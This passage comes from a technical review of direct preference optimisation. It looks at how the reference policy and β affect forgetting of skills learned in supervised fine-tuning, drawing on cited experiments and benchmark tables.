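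*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* also gives a bound for rounds that don't reach their exact solutions. It compares the average reward across K rounds with the reward from picking the best of n responses by the initial model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average falls short by at most β · log(n)/K plus an error term. With β = 0.1 and n = 16, the first term falls from 0.28 after one round to 0.03 after ten. The error term depends on how accurately each round reaches its own solution, and more rounds alone do not reduce it.

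The path a model takes during training can also matter in practice. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference to the current model during reinforcement learning gave a higher true reward than simply lowering β, although the two are equivalent in the idealised calculation. They attribute the benefit to flatter solutions, where small changes to the model affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate.

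### How tightly to hold the model

If moving the reference resembles lowering β, then the effect of lowering β with a fixed reference is relevant here. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this effect in DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models. One was the SFT model behind Zephyr, an early open chat model built on Mistral 7B, and the other was Tülu 2, built on Llama 2. They trained both for up to three passes over UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs.

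The table shows their win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The win rates are corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

| β | Mistral-based model | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text |

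Both models did best with a β well below 0.1, the value originally used for Zephyr and Tülu 2. But the safe range was narrow. At β = 0.01, the Mistral-based model reached its highest score, while Tülu 2 fell below its score before DPO. At 0.005, the Mistral-based model lost nearly four points and Tülu 2 stopped producing usable text.

A smaller β made the models better at ranking the pairs. Before DPO, the Mistral-based model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of held-out pairs. This rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. However, the model produced worse answers at 0.005 than at 0.01, so ranking accuracy can improve while the quality of a model's own responses declines.

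Liu and colleagues trace some of this sensitivity to individual tokens. The constraint applies to whole responses, so the probabilities of a few tokens can still change drastically. A fall of 10 in log-probability, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. DPO reduced the probability of the token that ends a response more than that of any other common token, and reduced it further when β was smaller. The Mistral-based model's average answer grew from 205 tokens before DPO to 359 after DPO with β = 0.01.

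These results come from two 2023 chat models tested on AlpacaEval, which measures instruction-following. They show that β strongly affects how much DPO changes a model, but the best β for AlpacaEval may not be the best for preserving distilled reasoning.

### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can prevent DPO from recovering when training moves in a bad direction. As the margin grows, the gradient weight shrinks. If the chosen responses have already begun to lose probability, the remaining gradient may be too weak to reverse the fall. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), updates the reference to strengthen the gradient again.

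The soft version changes the reference's weights after every step:

new reference = α · current model + (1 − α) · old reference.

The hard version replaces the reference with the current model every τ steps. Each replacement resets the margin to zero and the gradient weight to one half. Both versions can change the reference quickly. With α = 0.8, the original model's share of the soft reference falls below 1% after three updates. With τ = 32, one pass over UltraFeedback in batches of 128 pairs replaces the hard reference about 14 times.

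In a toy experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a tiny network to produce sequences of three actions, then ran each method on one preference pair. Across 100 runs, standard DPO shifted some probability to sequences outside the pair. Both methods with a moving reference raised the probability of the chosen sequence and lowered the probability of sequences outside the pair.

A related pattern appeared in Pythia 2.8B, a small language model trained on conversations. To reach the same KL divergence from the SFT model, TR-DPO used β = 0.03 and standard DPO used β = 0.01, which is consistent with the idea that updating the reference loosens the constraint. At that divergence, chosen and rejected responses both kept more of their probability under TR-DPO, and GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO model's answers higher. Lowering β with a fixed reference therefore did not reproduce the benefit.

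The gains on chat benchmarks were sometimes large. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 8.5 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, 18.2 after standard DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. But the DPO score was taken from an earlier paper with the same setup. The soft-update score also depended heavily on α, ranging from 16.8 to 27.3 on the same benchmark, and the two smallest values of α did slightly worse than standard DPO.

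Scores on other skills are more mixed. The table shows results for Llama 3 Instruct, which had already gone through extensive post-training. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
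| Before DPO | 24.9 | 61.0 | 86.5 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| Fixed reference | 40.3 | 65.2 | 80.0 | 88.7 | 39.5 |
| Soft updates | 43.5 | 59.0 | 78.7 | 91.5 | 40.0 |
| Hard updates | 42.8 | 51.6 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 38.4 |

Training with a fixed reference gained 4.2 points on MATH, while training with hard updates lost 9.4. On GSM8K, scores fell for all three versions, and hard updates lost the least. For the base model, every version improved on SFT in both tests. The fixed reference gained the most, with 13.8 points on MATH and 22.8 on GSM8K, compared with 10.3 and 16.8 for hard updates.

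These figures are weak evidence that a moving reference can improve chat while causing some loss of mathematical skill. The skill scores come from MixEval, a benchmark that combines parts of other tests, and some of those parts have very few questions. Every score on its graduate-level science questions was 0, 25 or 50, which suggests the set has only four questions.

Updating the reference policy during training added only about 4% to training time with soft updates and 3% with hard ones. But it requires developers to keep the reference in memory, because they can't compute its log-probabilities in advance.

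### Errors and preferences across rounds

Iterative DPO usually updates the reference at longer intervals, once per round. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The trained model then becomes the reference for the next round, although the reference can also stay fixed while the responses are regenerated. *Building Math Agents* includes versions that keep the original reference throughout, which limits how far the model can move from it, and versions that update it, which effectively optimise only for reward.

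Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested whether mistakes build up when each trained model becomes the reference for the next round. They ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B, with a reward model choosing the better responses, and deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's.

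| Share of pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With clean labels, the model improved in every round, so updating the reference alone did not cause a decline. With 10% of labels swapped, the model peaked in the second round and got worse in the third. The third-round drop was sharper on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

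Fu and Xue propose a reference that averages the weights of all the models so far, including the SFT model, in learned proportions. This reference raised the third-round win rate to 68.4% with 10% of labels swapped and to 70.8% with clean labels. A simple average reached 63.7% with swapped labels and also avoided the drop.

These results are consistent with errors passing through the reference, but they do not isolate that cause. Each round also continues from the previous model's weights and trains on newly corrupted labels, either of which could spread mistakes. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in every round would separate these effects, but the experiment did not include such a run.

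Developers also run DPO in sequence to teach different preferences, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026). They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They used the model from the end of the first stage as the reference for the second.

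They evaluated everything against the original model instead. Log-ratios add up, so a pair's margin after two stages is its margin from the first stage plus the change in the second. In one experiment, the average margin on harmlessness pairs fell from 0.925 after the first stage to 0.707 after the second, a partial loss of the earlier gain. Measuring only against the second stage's own reference would give −0.218 and would not show the earlier gain.

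The next table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which the model favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did. All figures are for the first preference, and 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | First preference | Second preference | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
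| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 82.4 | 84.1 |

The second stage weakened the first preference in five of the eight cases and slightly strengthened it in three. Compatible preferences, such as honesty and instruction-following, reinforced each other. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strong harmlessness preference persisted after helpfulness training, but the weaker helpfulness preference declined after harmlessness training. In the last case, the average margin nearly doubled even though the percentage fell, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

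Direct conflict between the two preferences doesn't seem to explain the losses. Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients for the old and new preferences and found them almost at right angles in every case. Indirect drift is a plausible alternative, although they measured only the adapters, and only five to eight times per run.

In the study, results with a previous-stage reference ranged from partial loss to improvement. The study did not compare these results with those from a fixed training reference. It also measured the probabilities of existing responses, so it cannot show whether the model lost skills such as solving equations.

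### Stronger and compressed references

The reference need not be an earlier version of the model in training. If it is a stronger model with a higher log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses, the margin starts below zero. With β = 1, for example, a log-ratio that is higher by 2 gives a margin of −2 and a gradient weight of 0.88, compared with 0.5 at a margin of zero. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the model lags behind the reference.

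Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2 by itself, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.40. The table shows the best result for each combination across all values of β.

| Trained model | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based model | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
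| Tülu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The Mistral-based model gained most from a reference that also descended from Mistral 7B, even though it was not the strongest reference. Tülu 2, which is based on an earlier Llama model, gained a little from Llama 3. With the Mistral reference, it scored lower after DPO than before and produced degenerate text whenever β was 0.1 or lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. The pattern is only suggestive, because they trained just two models with two references and did not measure resemblance directly.

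A suitable outside reference also worked best with a much larger β, around 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which makes sense if the reference is better than the fine-tuned model that training starts from. But the constraint then no longer keeps the model close to that fine-tuned model, so any skill the fine-tuned model has and the reference lacks loses whatever protection it had when the reference was a copy of the fine-tuned model.

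Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, make a related argument about references that have lost rare behaviours. They use "distillation" to mean training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output, often in a way that favours its most typical text. The smaller model may almost never produce a rare but desirable response. During reinforcement learning, the reward then has few examples of that response to reinforce, and the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference, discourages the model from producing it more often. They recommend running preference optimisation on the larger model before distilling it.

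They also argue that DPO's gradient nearly vanishes for rare chosen responses, but this depends on β and the stage of training. When the model starts as a copy of the reference, the margin is zero, so the gradient's weight is one half, however rare the response. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one. By the time training has made the two equally likely, the weight has fallen to 0.33 with β = 0.1, but to 0.001 with β = 1. The obstacle is therefore serious when β is large but modest at the values developers commonly use.

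Cha and Cho tested the order of training on simple mixtures of Gaussian distributions, where they could remove particular clusters from the reference. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning the fuller model before compressing it gave higher and more consistent rewards than compressing it first. They then repeated the comparison with SmolLM2 language models, compressing from 360 million weights to 135 million. Aligning the larger model before compressing it again gave higher rewards.

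The language experiment is weaker evidence about rare behaviours than the Gaussian one. Its target was a model trained on the 360-million-weight model's most typical text, so the experiment rewarded common responses. The two routes also aligned models of different sizes, and all the text came from the single prompt "The".

Reasoning distillation could still create a similar problem. A model that has learned almost only from long traces may rarely give a brief answer, and using it as the frozen reference would preserve that tendency along with its skills. Cha and Cho did not test this, since their models learned to imitate general text rather than worked reasoning.

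### Training without a reference

Removing q from the DPO loss makes the implicit reward β · log p(y), so the loss compares the two responses' probabilities directly. Liu and colleagues prove that this corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution, in which a page of random characters is as likely as a correct proof of the same length. The penalty therefore pulls the model towards randomness and contains no information about what the model learned in SFT.

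In tests on the Mistral-based model, this version scored at most 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 for DPO with its best β. This version needed β = 100 to reach that score, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, more than three times the model's average before training.

Practical reference-free methods add other restraints. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage, and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. ORPO combines an SFT loss on the chosen response, which acts as a retention term, with a term that raises that response's odds relative to the rejected one. Neither method compares the model with its starting checkpoint, so how far the model moves from it depends on the length of training, the size of the updates and, for ORPO, the text of the chosen responses.

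ORPO originally appeared to outperform DPO, but that comparison used Zephyr as the DPO model, and its developers had set β to 0.1. Liu and colleagues report 14.7 for ORPO, above Zephyr's 13.42 but below their own 16.25 for DPO at β = 0.01. A comparison between methods can therefore depend on how carefully researchers tuned the reference constraint. It also gives little evidence about retention. Mathematics scores in particular can fall after SimPO even as chat scores improve.

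Reinforcement learning has moved away from fixed references more than DPO has. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent projects, including Olmo 3, have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve results. A reward model can become unreliable on unfamiliar text, whereas a program that checks answers remains accurate however far the model drifts from the reference. However, the program protects only the skills it tests.

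### Skills outside the preference data

Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, compares the model with its reference only on the responses in those pairs. If training on emails changed shared weights in a way that halved the probability the model assigns to a correct proof, that drop would not affect the margin or the loss.

The KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the current model writes, but only in response to the training prompts. If those prompts include no mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't directly measure drift in mathematics.

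A frozen reference can still protect other skills indirectly by limiting the total training pressure. The gradient weight falls to 0.1 when the log-ratio gap between the responses has widened by about 2.2/β, which is 4.4 for β = 0.5, 22 for β = 0.1 and 220 for β = 0.01. With a larger β, the weight falls after a smaller change, which usually leaves less opportunity for side effects. Frequent updates to the reference remove much of this limit, because each one restores the weight to one half.

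A fixed reference policy limits harmless and harmful side effects of preference optimisation alike. To protect mathematical reasoning directly, developers need mathematics in the training data. For example, they can apply a retention term to mathematical solutions or penalise KL divergence on mathematical prompts.

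## The case that earlier skills are erased

On this view, the model loses earlier skills because developers train it in stages, and each stage minimises only its own loss. Nothing in the DPO loss rewards the model for keeping what it learned in SFT, so if the two stages need different values for the same weights, DPO overwrites the values SFT set.

### When two losses conflict

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, turn this argument into a theorem. They consider a model that goes through SFT and DPO one after the other on different datasets, and judge it by a weighted sum of the two losses:

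λ · (DPO loss) + (1 − λ) · (SFT loss),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each loss matters. They prove that for some pairs of datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible value of this sum, however long both stages run.

The proof constructs such a case. The model has one adjustable weight, θ, and each prompt has two possible answers. On the SFT prompt, the training answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ/2)), so SFT raises θ. On the preference prompt, the chosen response has probability 1/(1 + e^(θ/2)), so DPO lowers θ. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the model can improve on one task only by getting worse on the other. An intermediate value of θ would be a compromise, but each stage moves θ past it.

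The proof runs DPO before SFT, the reverse of the usual order, but the same example shows what happens when DPO comes last. Suppose SFT has raised θ to 4, which gives its answer a probability of 88%, and DPO then starts with that model as its frozen reference. The reward margin is β · (4 − θ)/2. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only when θ reaches about −40, where the SFT answer has a probability of about two in a billion. With β = 1, the weight reaches 0.1 at a θ of about −0.4, where the SFT answer still has a probability of 45%. A larger β ties the model more closely to the reference and slows the decline of the SFT answer, but DPO keeps lowering θ.

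Fernando and colleagues also argue, but do not prove, that a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting in general, because it applies only to the preference prompts, which come from a different distribution than the SFT prompts.

The theorem shows that sequential training can fail, but not how often it does. With only one weight, the tasks must conflict, whereas a real model has billions of weights and may be able to satisfy both losses. In a second illustration with two weights, some weight values satisfied both losses and sequential training still did not find them, although that run also used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

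The researchers looked for similar conflicts in two real datasets, one for SFT and one for preferences. Even the most closely matched prompts were only moderately similar, and mostly in sentence structure. For some of these pairs, the SFT answer and the chosen response had almost nothing in common. This may indicate a conflict, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is less conclusive than their constructed example.

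### Training on both datasets at once

If the order of the stages causes the problem, one remedy is to combine them. Fernando and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first, ALRIGHT, uses the DPO loss with probability λ at each step and the SFT loss otherwise. They prove that it approaches the best compromise between the two losses as training gets longer, at least in a simplified model where training changes only the final layer. The second, MAXRIGHT, trains at each step on whichever loss is further from its own best value, after weighting by λ. Both methods take about as long as sequential training. Computing both losses at every step, which they call Mix, took up to 58% longer.

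They compared these methods on Llama 3 8B, using 24,000 SFT examples and 6,000 preference pairs. The sequential version ran SFT first. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the percentage of the model's responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the chosen responses in the preference dataset. The columns give the share of training devoted to DPO.

| | MMLU, 25% | MMLU, 50% | MMLU, 75% | Win rate, 25% | Win rate, 50% | Win rate, 75% |
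|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

Joint training raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points over sequential training. But the win rate measures what the preference data teaches, and DPO was the last stage of sequential training, so this gain is not evidence that joint training preserved an earlier skill. The differences on MMLU ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.8, and MMLU mostly tests what a model learns in pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

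A smaller experiment with Pythia-1B is more directly relevant. Models trained with SFT and then DPO ended with a lower DPO loss than models trained on both jointly, while their SFT loss was similar or considerably higher. The erasure view predicts this pattern. But SFT loss measures the probability a model assigns to the training answers, and a model can assign less probability to a particular worked solution and still be able to solve the problem.

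Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) had already reported the problem in a commercial system in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. They used both reinforcement learning and DPO to align the models behind ChatGLM, a Chinese chat service, working with models of 6 billion and 32 billion weights. The trained models won 15% more comparisons on Chinese alignment tasks than the SFT version, but preference training could also cause what they call "capability shifting". To counter this, they kept training on SFT data at the same time, with the ordinary next-token loss.

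This is effectively joint training. The retention term trains the model on the chosen responses in the preference data, whereas Hou and colleagues train it again on the SFT examples. Their remedy can therefore protect a skill that is absent from the preference data.

### Arithmetic after preference optimisation

The best-known measured losses are on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) applied nine preference methods to four models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and GSM8K scores fell in 29 of the 36 combinations. DPO and SimPO each lowered the score most on Llama 3 Instruct, from 68.7 to 49.8 with DPO and to 50.7 with SimPO. Neither method changed any of the four models' MMLU scores by more than two points, so the models had not become worse at everything.

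Methods that include an SFT loss on the chosen response generally lowered scores less. On Llama 3 Instruct, the four methods with this loss lowered the score by 1.3 to 4.1 points, while the five without it lowered it by 10.5 to 24.8. In a later experiment with better preference labels, adding the loss to SimPO raised its score from 55.7 to 64.1. The one large exception was RRHF, a ranking method that includes an SFT loss, which reduced the Mistral base model's score from 28.1 to 4.8.

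Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the drops, including the training data, the settings and a mismatch between the training chat format and the test format. They also point to likelihood displacement, which could be especially harmful in mathematics because changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong.

A second set of measurements shows that the result depends on how models are tested. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a GSM8K score of 75.7 for Llama 3 Instruct before any further training, seven points higher than Meng and colleagues found. The public SimPO model, which appears to be the same in both studies, lost 5 points in one and 13 in the other. In the newer tests, Llama 3 Instruct lost only 0.3 points after DPO, but the Mistral base model still fell from 38.8 to 31.8.

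In October 2026, Qu, Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in *LSC-DPO*. Their own method, LSC-DPO, adjusts β during training to keep the gradient weight near a target of about 0.4. They trained Llama 3 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B on the two public datasets that Meng and colleagues had used for their base models. The table shows their GSM8K scores beside the 2024 results for Llama 3. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and R-DPO corrects for length. CPO and SLiC-HF compare responses without a reference policy and, like ORPO, include an SFT loss.

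| | SFT loss included | Llama 3 base, 2024 | Llama 3 Instruct, 2024 | Llama 3 base, 2026 | Qwen3 base, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 46.3 | 68.7 | 49.2 | 82.2 |
| DPO | No | 38.7 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 84.5 |
| IPO | No | 22.7 | 58.2 | 54.4 | 84.2 |
| KTO | No | 39.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | No | 31.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 84.8 |
| R-DPO | No | 39.3 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 84.2 |
| CPO | Yes | 46.9 | 67.4 | 48.2 | 83.6 |
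| SLiC-HF | Yes | 48.8 | 66.6 | 46.5 | 80.0 |
| ORPO | Yes | 50.0 | 64.6 | 44.4 | 67.5 |

The 2026 results show no consistent decline. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all raised GSM8K scores on both models, as did LSC-DPO, which reached 54.0 on Llama 3 and 84.5 on Qwen3. The apparent benefit of including an SFT loss also disappeared. ORPO and SLiC-HF, two of the three methods that include one, now lowered scores on both models, and ORPO reduced Qwen3's score by almost 15 points.

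The two Llama 3 base columns are the most puzzling, because the training was so similar. DPO scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 in both studies, 18.2 in 2024 and 19.2 in 2026, but arithmetic scores fell by 7.7 points in the first and rose by 5.8 in the second. Qu and colleagues also ran their own tests on the public SimPO models and report "highly similar results". If those models keep their arithmetic under the newer tests, much of the 2024 decline came from how the researchers measured it.

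The same paper also reports results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems on which a judge model compares answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Meng and colleagues had found that DPO raised the Llama 3 base model's score from 3.3 to 15.9. When Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead, the SFT model scored 26.4 and the DPO model 16.3, and all eight preference-trained models they tested did worse than the SFT model. Because these scores depend on a judge's opinion of each answer, they can't show whether the models had become less able to solve the problems.

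The GSM8K results are also limited evidence on whether DPO erases skills learned in SFT. The base models' SFT data consisted of general conversations, so the models presumably learned most of their arithmetic in pretraining. A stricter test would be to teach a model a specific skill in SFT and then run DPO on data that leaves that skill out.

### A skill that SFT taught and DPO damaged

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026) comes close to such a test. Yuan used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, and questions about the financial filings of US companies. He or she first trained a small LoRA adapter with SFT on 862 examples, then continued training the same adapter with DPO. The DPO stage used a frozen copy of the SFT version as the reference and included a retention term on the chosen responses.

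The preference data contained 549 training pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the chosen response called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool.

Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each:

- In routing, the model had to sort a request into one of five categories by writing a label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.
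- In the tool-call task, it had to write a request to a software tool in JSON, a structured data format.
- In extraction, it had to copy a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a filing date from a passage into three JSON fields.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over eight training runs with different random seeds.

| Task | In the SFT data | In the preference data | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
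|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Yes | No | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |
| JSON tool calls | Yes | Yes | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Extraction | No | No | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |

Routing accuracy fell in every run, by between 17 and 45 points. For the other two tasks, Yuan used an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a change larger than 5 points. An ordinary significance test can miss a real loss when there is too little data, and researchers may then wrongly conclude that a skill survived. Extraction passed, but tool calls narrowly failed because one of the two confidence intervals reached a loss of 5.3 points. Yuan chose the limit and the analysis after two pilot runs and before the other six.

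The pattern fits the erasure view well. The model learned the routing labels during SFT, the preference data contained no examples of them, and performance on them fell the most. The model also learned tool calls during SFT, but the preference data included them, and performance fell only slightly. SFT did not cover the extraction format, so the model's ability to produce it must have come from earlier training, and DPO barely changed that ability.

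The use of LoRA may help explain this. The original weights stayed frozen, so DPO could not overwrite them. Everything learned in SFT was stored in the adapter's 1.57 million weights, which DPO also changed. If extraction relied mainly on the original weights and routing on the adapter, DPO would be much more likely to damage routing. In full fine-tuning, DPO can change every weight, so older skills would lose this protection, but newer ones would no longer be confined to so few weights.

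Yuan offers a different explanation, based on format. Most of the preference pairs rewarded long, detailed prose, which is very different from a single label. But the three JSON fields in the extraction task are also short, and extraction performance hardly fell. Familiar content may have helped with extraction, since at least 81 of the 160 questions involved a company and section that also appeared in the source filings for the preference data. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

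### What went wrong in the routing answers

By the end of training, 25.8% of the routing answers used a valid label for the wrong category. Another 10.6% used labels the model had made up, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Restricting the model to the five valid labels would prevent made-up ones, but even if all those answers became correct, accuracy would reach only about 74%, almost 20 points below its starting level. The model clearly kept some of the skill, however, because choosing labels at random would give 20% accuracy.

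Average accuracy had already fallen to 85.2% after 20 of the 180 training steps. It dropped to 58.7% when the reward margin was about 3, then recovered slightly to 63.6% as the margin rose to almost 7. The recovery came entirely from fewer invented labels. The share of answers with a valid but wrong label rose throughout, from 14.8% at step 20 to 25.8% at the end.

A scoring error made extraction appear to collapse at the same point in training. The original scoring program required an exact match, so it marked "1" wrong when the expected answer was "Item 1". Average accuracy was 61.6% under this rule and 98.8% when Yuan counted the two forms as equivalent. In one run, 69 of the 72 apparent errors under the exact-match rule were correct answers in a different form. The model had changed how it wrote section numbers but could still find them, and by the end of training most answers had returned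 to the expected form.

The same correction does not remove the loss in routing, where a different label means a different category. Yuan found the scoring problem in a pilot run and set the new rule before the main experiment, so the extraction result does not depend on a rule chosen afterwards.

### Why the retention term did not prevent the loss

At the start of training in this experiment, the retention term pushed up the chosen response twice as strongly as the DPO loss did, with a strength of 0.5 compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Long responses do not dilute the term's relative strength, because this version of DPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, just as the retention term does.

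The retention term also worked on the responses it covered. The chosen responses ended training about as probable as they began, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from pushing down the rejected ones. In the compressed 4-bit version of the model that Yuan trained, each token of a rejected response became, on average, about a million times less likely than under the reference policy. Routing still lost 30 points, so preserving the probability of the chosen responses did not protect a skill outside the preference data.

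This does not prove that pushing down the rejected responses caused the damage, because the updates from the chosen responses and the retention term also changed the adapter, and all three could have affected routing. A run without the retention term would help separate their effects, but Yuan did not include one.

Changes in probability also do not account for the size of the losses. On the uncompressed model, each token of a correct answer became on average about 77% less likely for routing, 65% for tool calls and 14% for extraction. Routing lost more than eight times as many points as tool calls, although their drops in probability were fairly close. A correct answer can lose much of its probability and still be the model's most likely output, especially when a strict format leaves few alternatives. In line with this, most tool-call errors were in the ticker symbol, the one part that the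 model had to fill in freely.

The reward margin is an equally unreliable guide to damage. Yuan cites a 2026 study by Marco Pollanen that trained a Llama model with different values of β and found a correlation of −0.91 between the resulting models' margins and their performance on logic tasks, so models with larger margins tended to reason worse. Within Yuan's runs, however, average routing accuracy rose slightly while the margin more than doubled, so a larger margin does not always mean more damage.

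The experiment covers one small model, three narrow tasks and artificial preference pairs that were easy to tell apart. The routing skill was a recently learned mapping from requests to five labels, which may be more fragile than a method of reasoning practised on many thousands of problems. Yuan measured the model's default answers, so the 30-point drop could mean that DPO overwrote the knowledge, or that the model still had it and would have used it if given a few examples in the prompt.

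## The case that earlier skills are kept or repaired

In Yuan's experiment, DPO lowered the model's score by 30 points on a skill it had just learned, but by less than one point on extraction, which it could already do before fine-tuning. If the second result is typical, SFT causes most of the damage in post-training and DPO adds little. DPO might even repair some of that damage, because preference pairs can reward behaviour that SFT had weakened. The evidence for this is strongest for general abilities that a model has had for a long time, and more mixed for skills it has just learned from SFT.

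### A broad test of what training changes

Thede and colleagues further trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 billion and 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. They compared SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. The SFT data contained 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain, and the preference data contained 126,000 pairs, 40% of them from the domain. The rest of both sets was general. The models' developers had already fine-tuned all seven, so the runs with DPO alone show how well earlier skills survive an additional preference stage.

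The tests draw on 28 existing benchmarks and fall into three groups:

- what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, and how well these hold up in other languages
- what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers and how long its answers are
- how it carries out instructions, including keeping to a format, using software tools and respecting what it agreed earlier in a conversation

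Every result is a percentage change from the original model's score, so a fall of 10% takes a score of 80 down to 72. Not every fall is harmful. In the second group, shorter answers count as a decline, but a busy lawyer might prefer them.

### Large losses from SFT and small ones from DPO

DPO alone lowered scores by an average of 2.43%. To check that the data did not cause the difference from SFT, Thede and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of training examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size. Scores fell by an average of 2.71% with DPO and 12.66% with SFT.

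The gap also appears in individual abilities after legal training. SFT lowered scores for knowledge and basic skills by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, mostly because scores fell in mathematics and programming, while DPO alone largely preserved them. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2% after SFT and 1.2% after DPO. SFT also made Llama's written reasoning less coherent and cut the number of steps by 13.6%. Both methods lowered performance in other languages the most, by around 9% after DPO and up to 29.4% after SFT.

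When DPO followed SFT, some of these losses shrank. Llama's instruction following was 13.5% below its original level after SFT but only 1.7% below it after DPO. The share of relevant points that its answers covered went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above. Mathematics partly recovered, but programming did so less consistently. DPO also caused some losses when applied alone. It made Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests and Qwen models 5.3% worse at using tools.

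These results are good evidence that a preference stage need not cause broad damage. The recovery is harder to interpret. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that it may be superficial, for example if a model covers more points only because it pads its answers. Their set-up also made recovery more likely than in a typical training pipeline.

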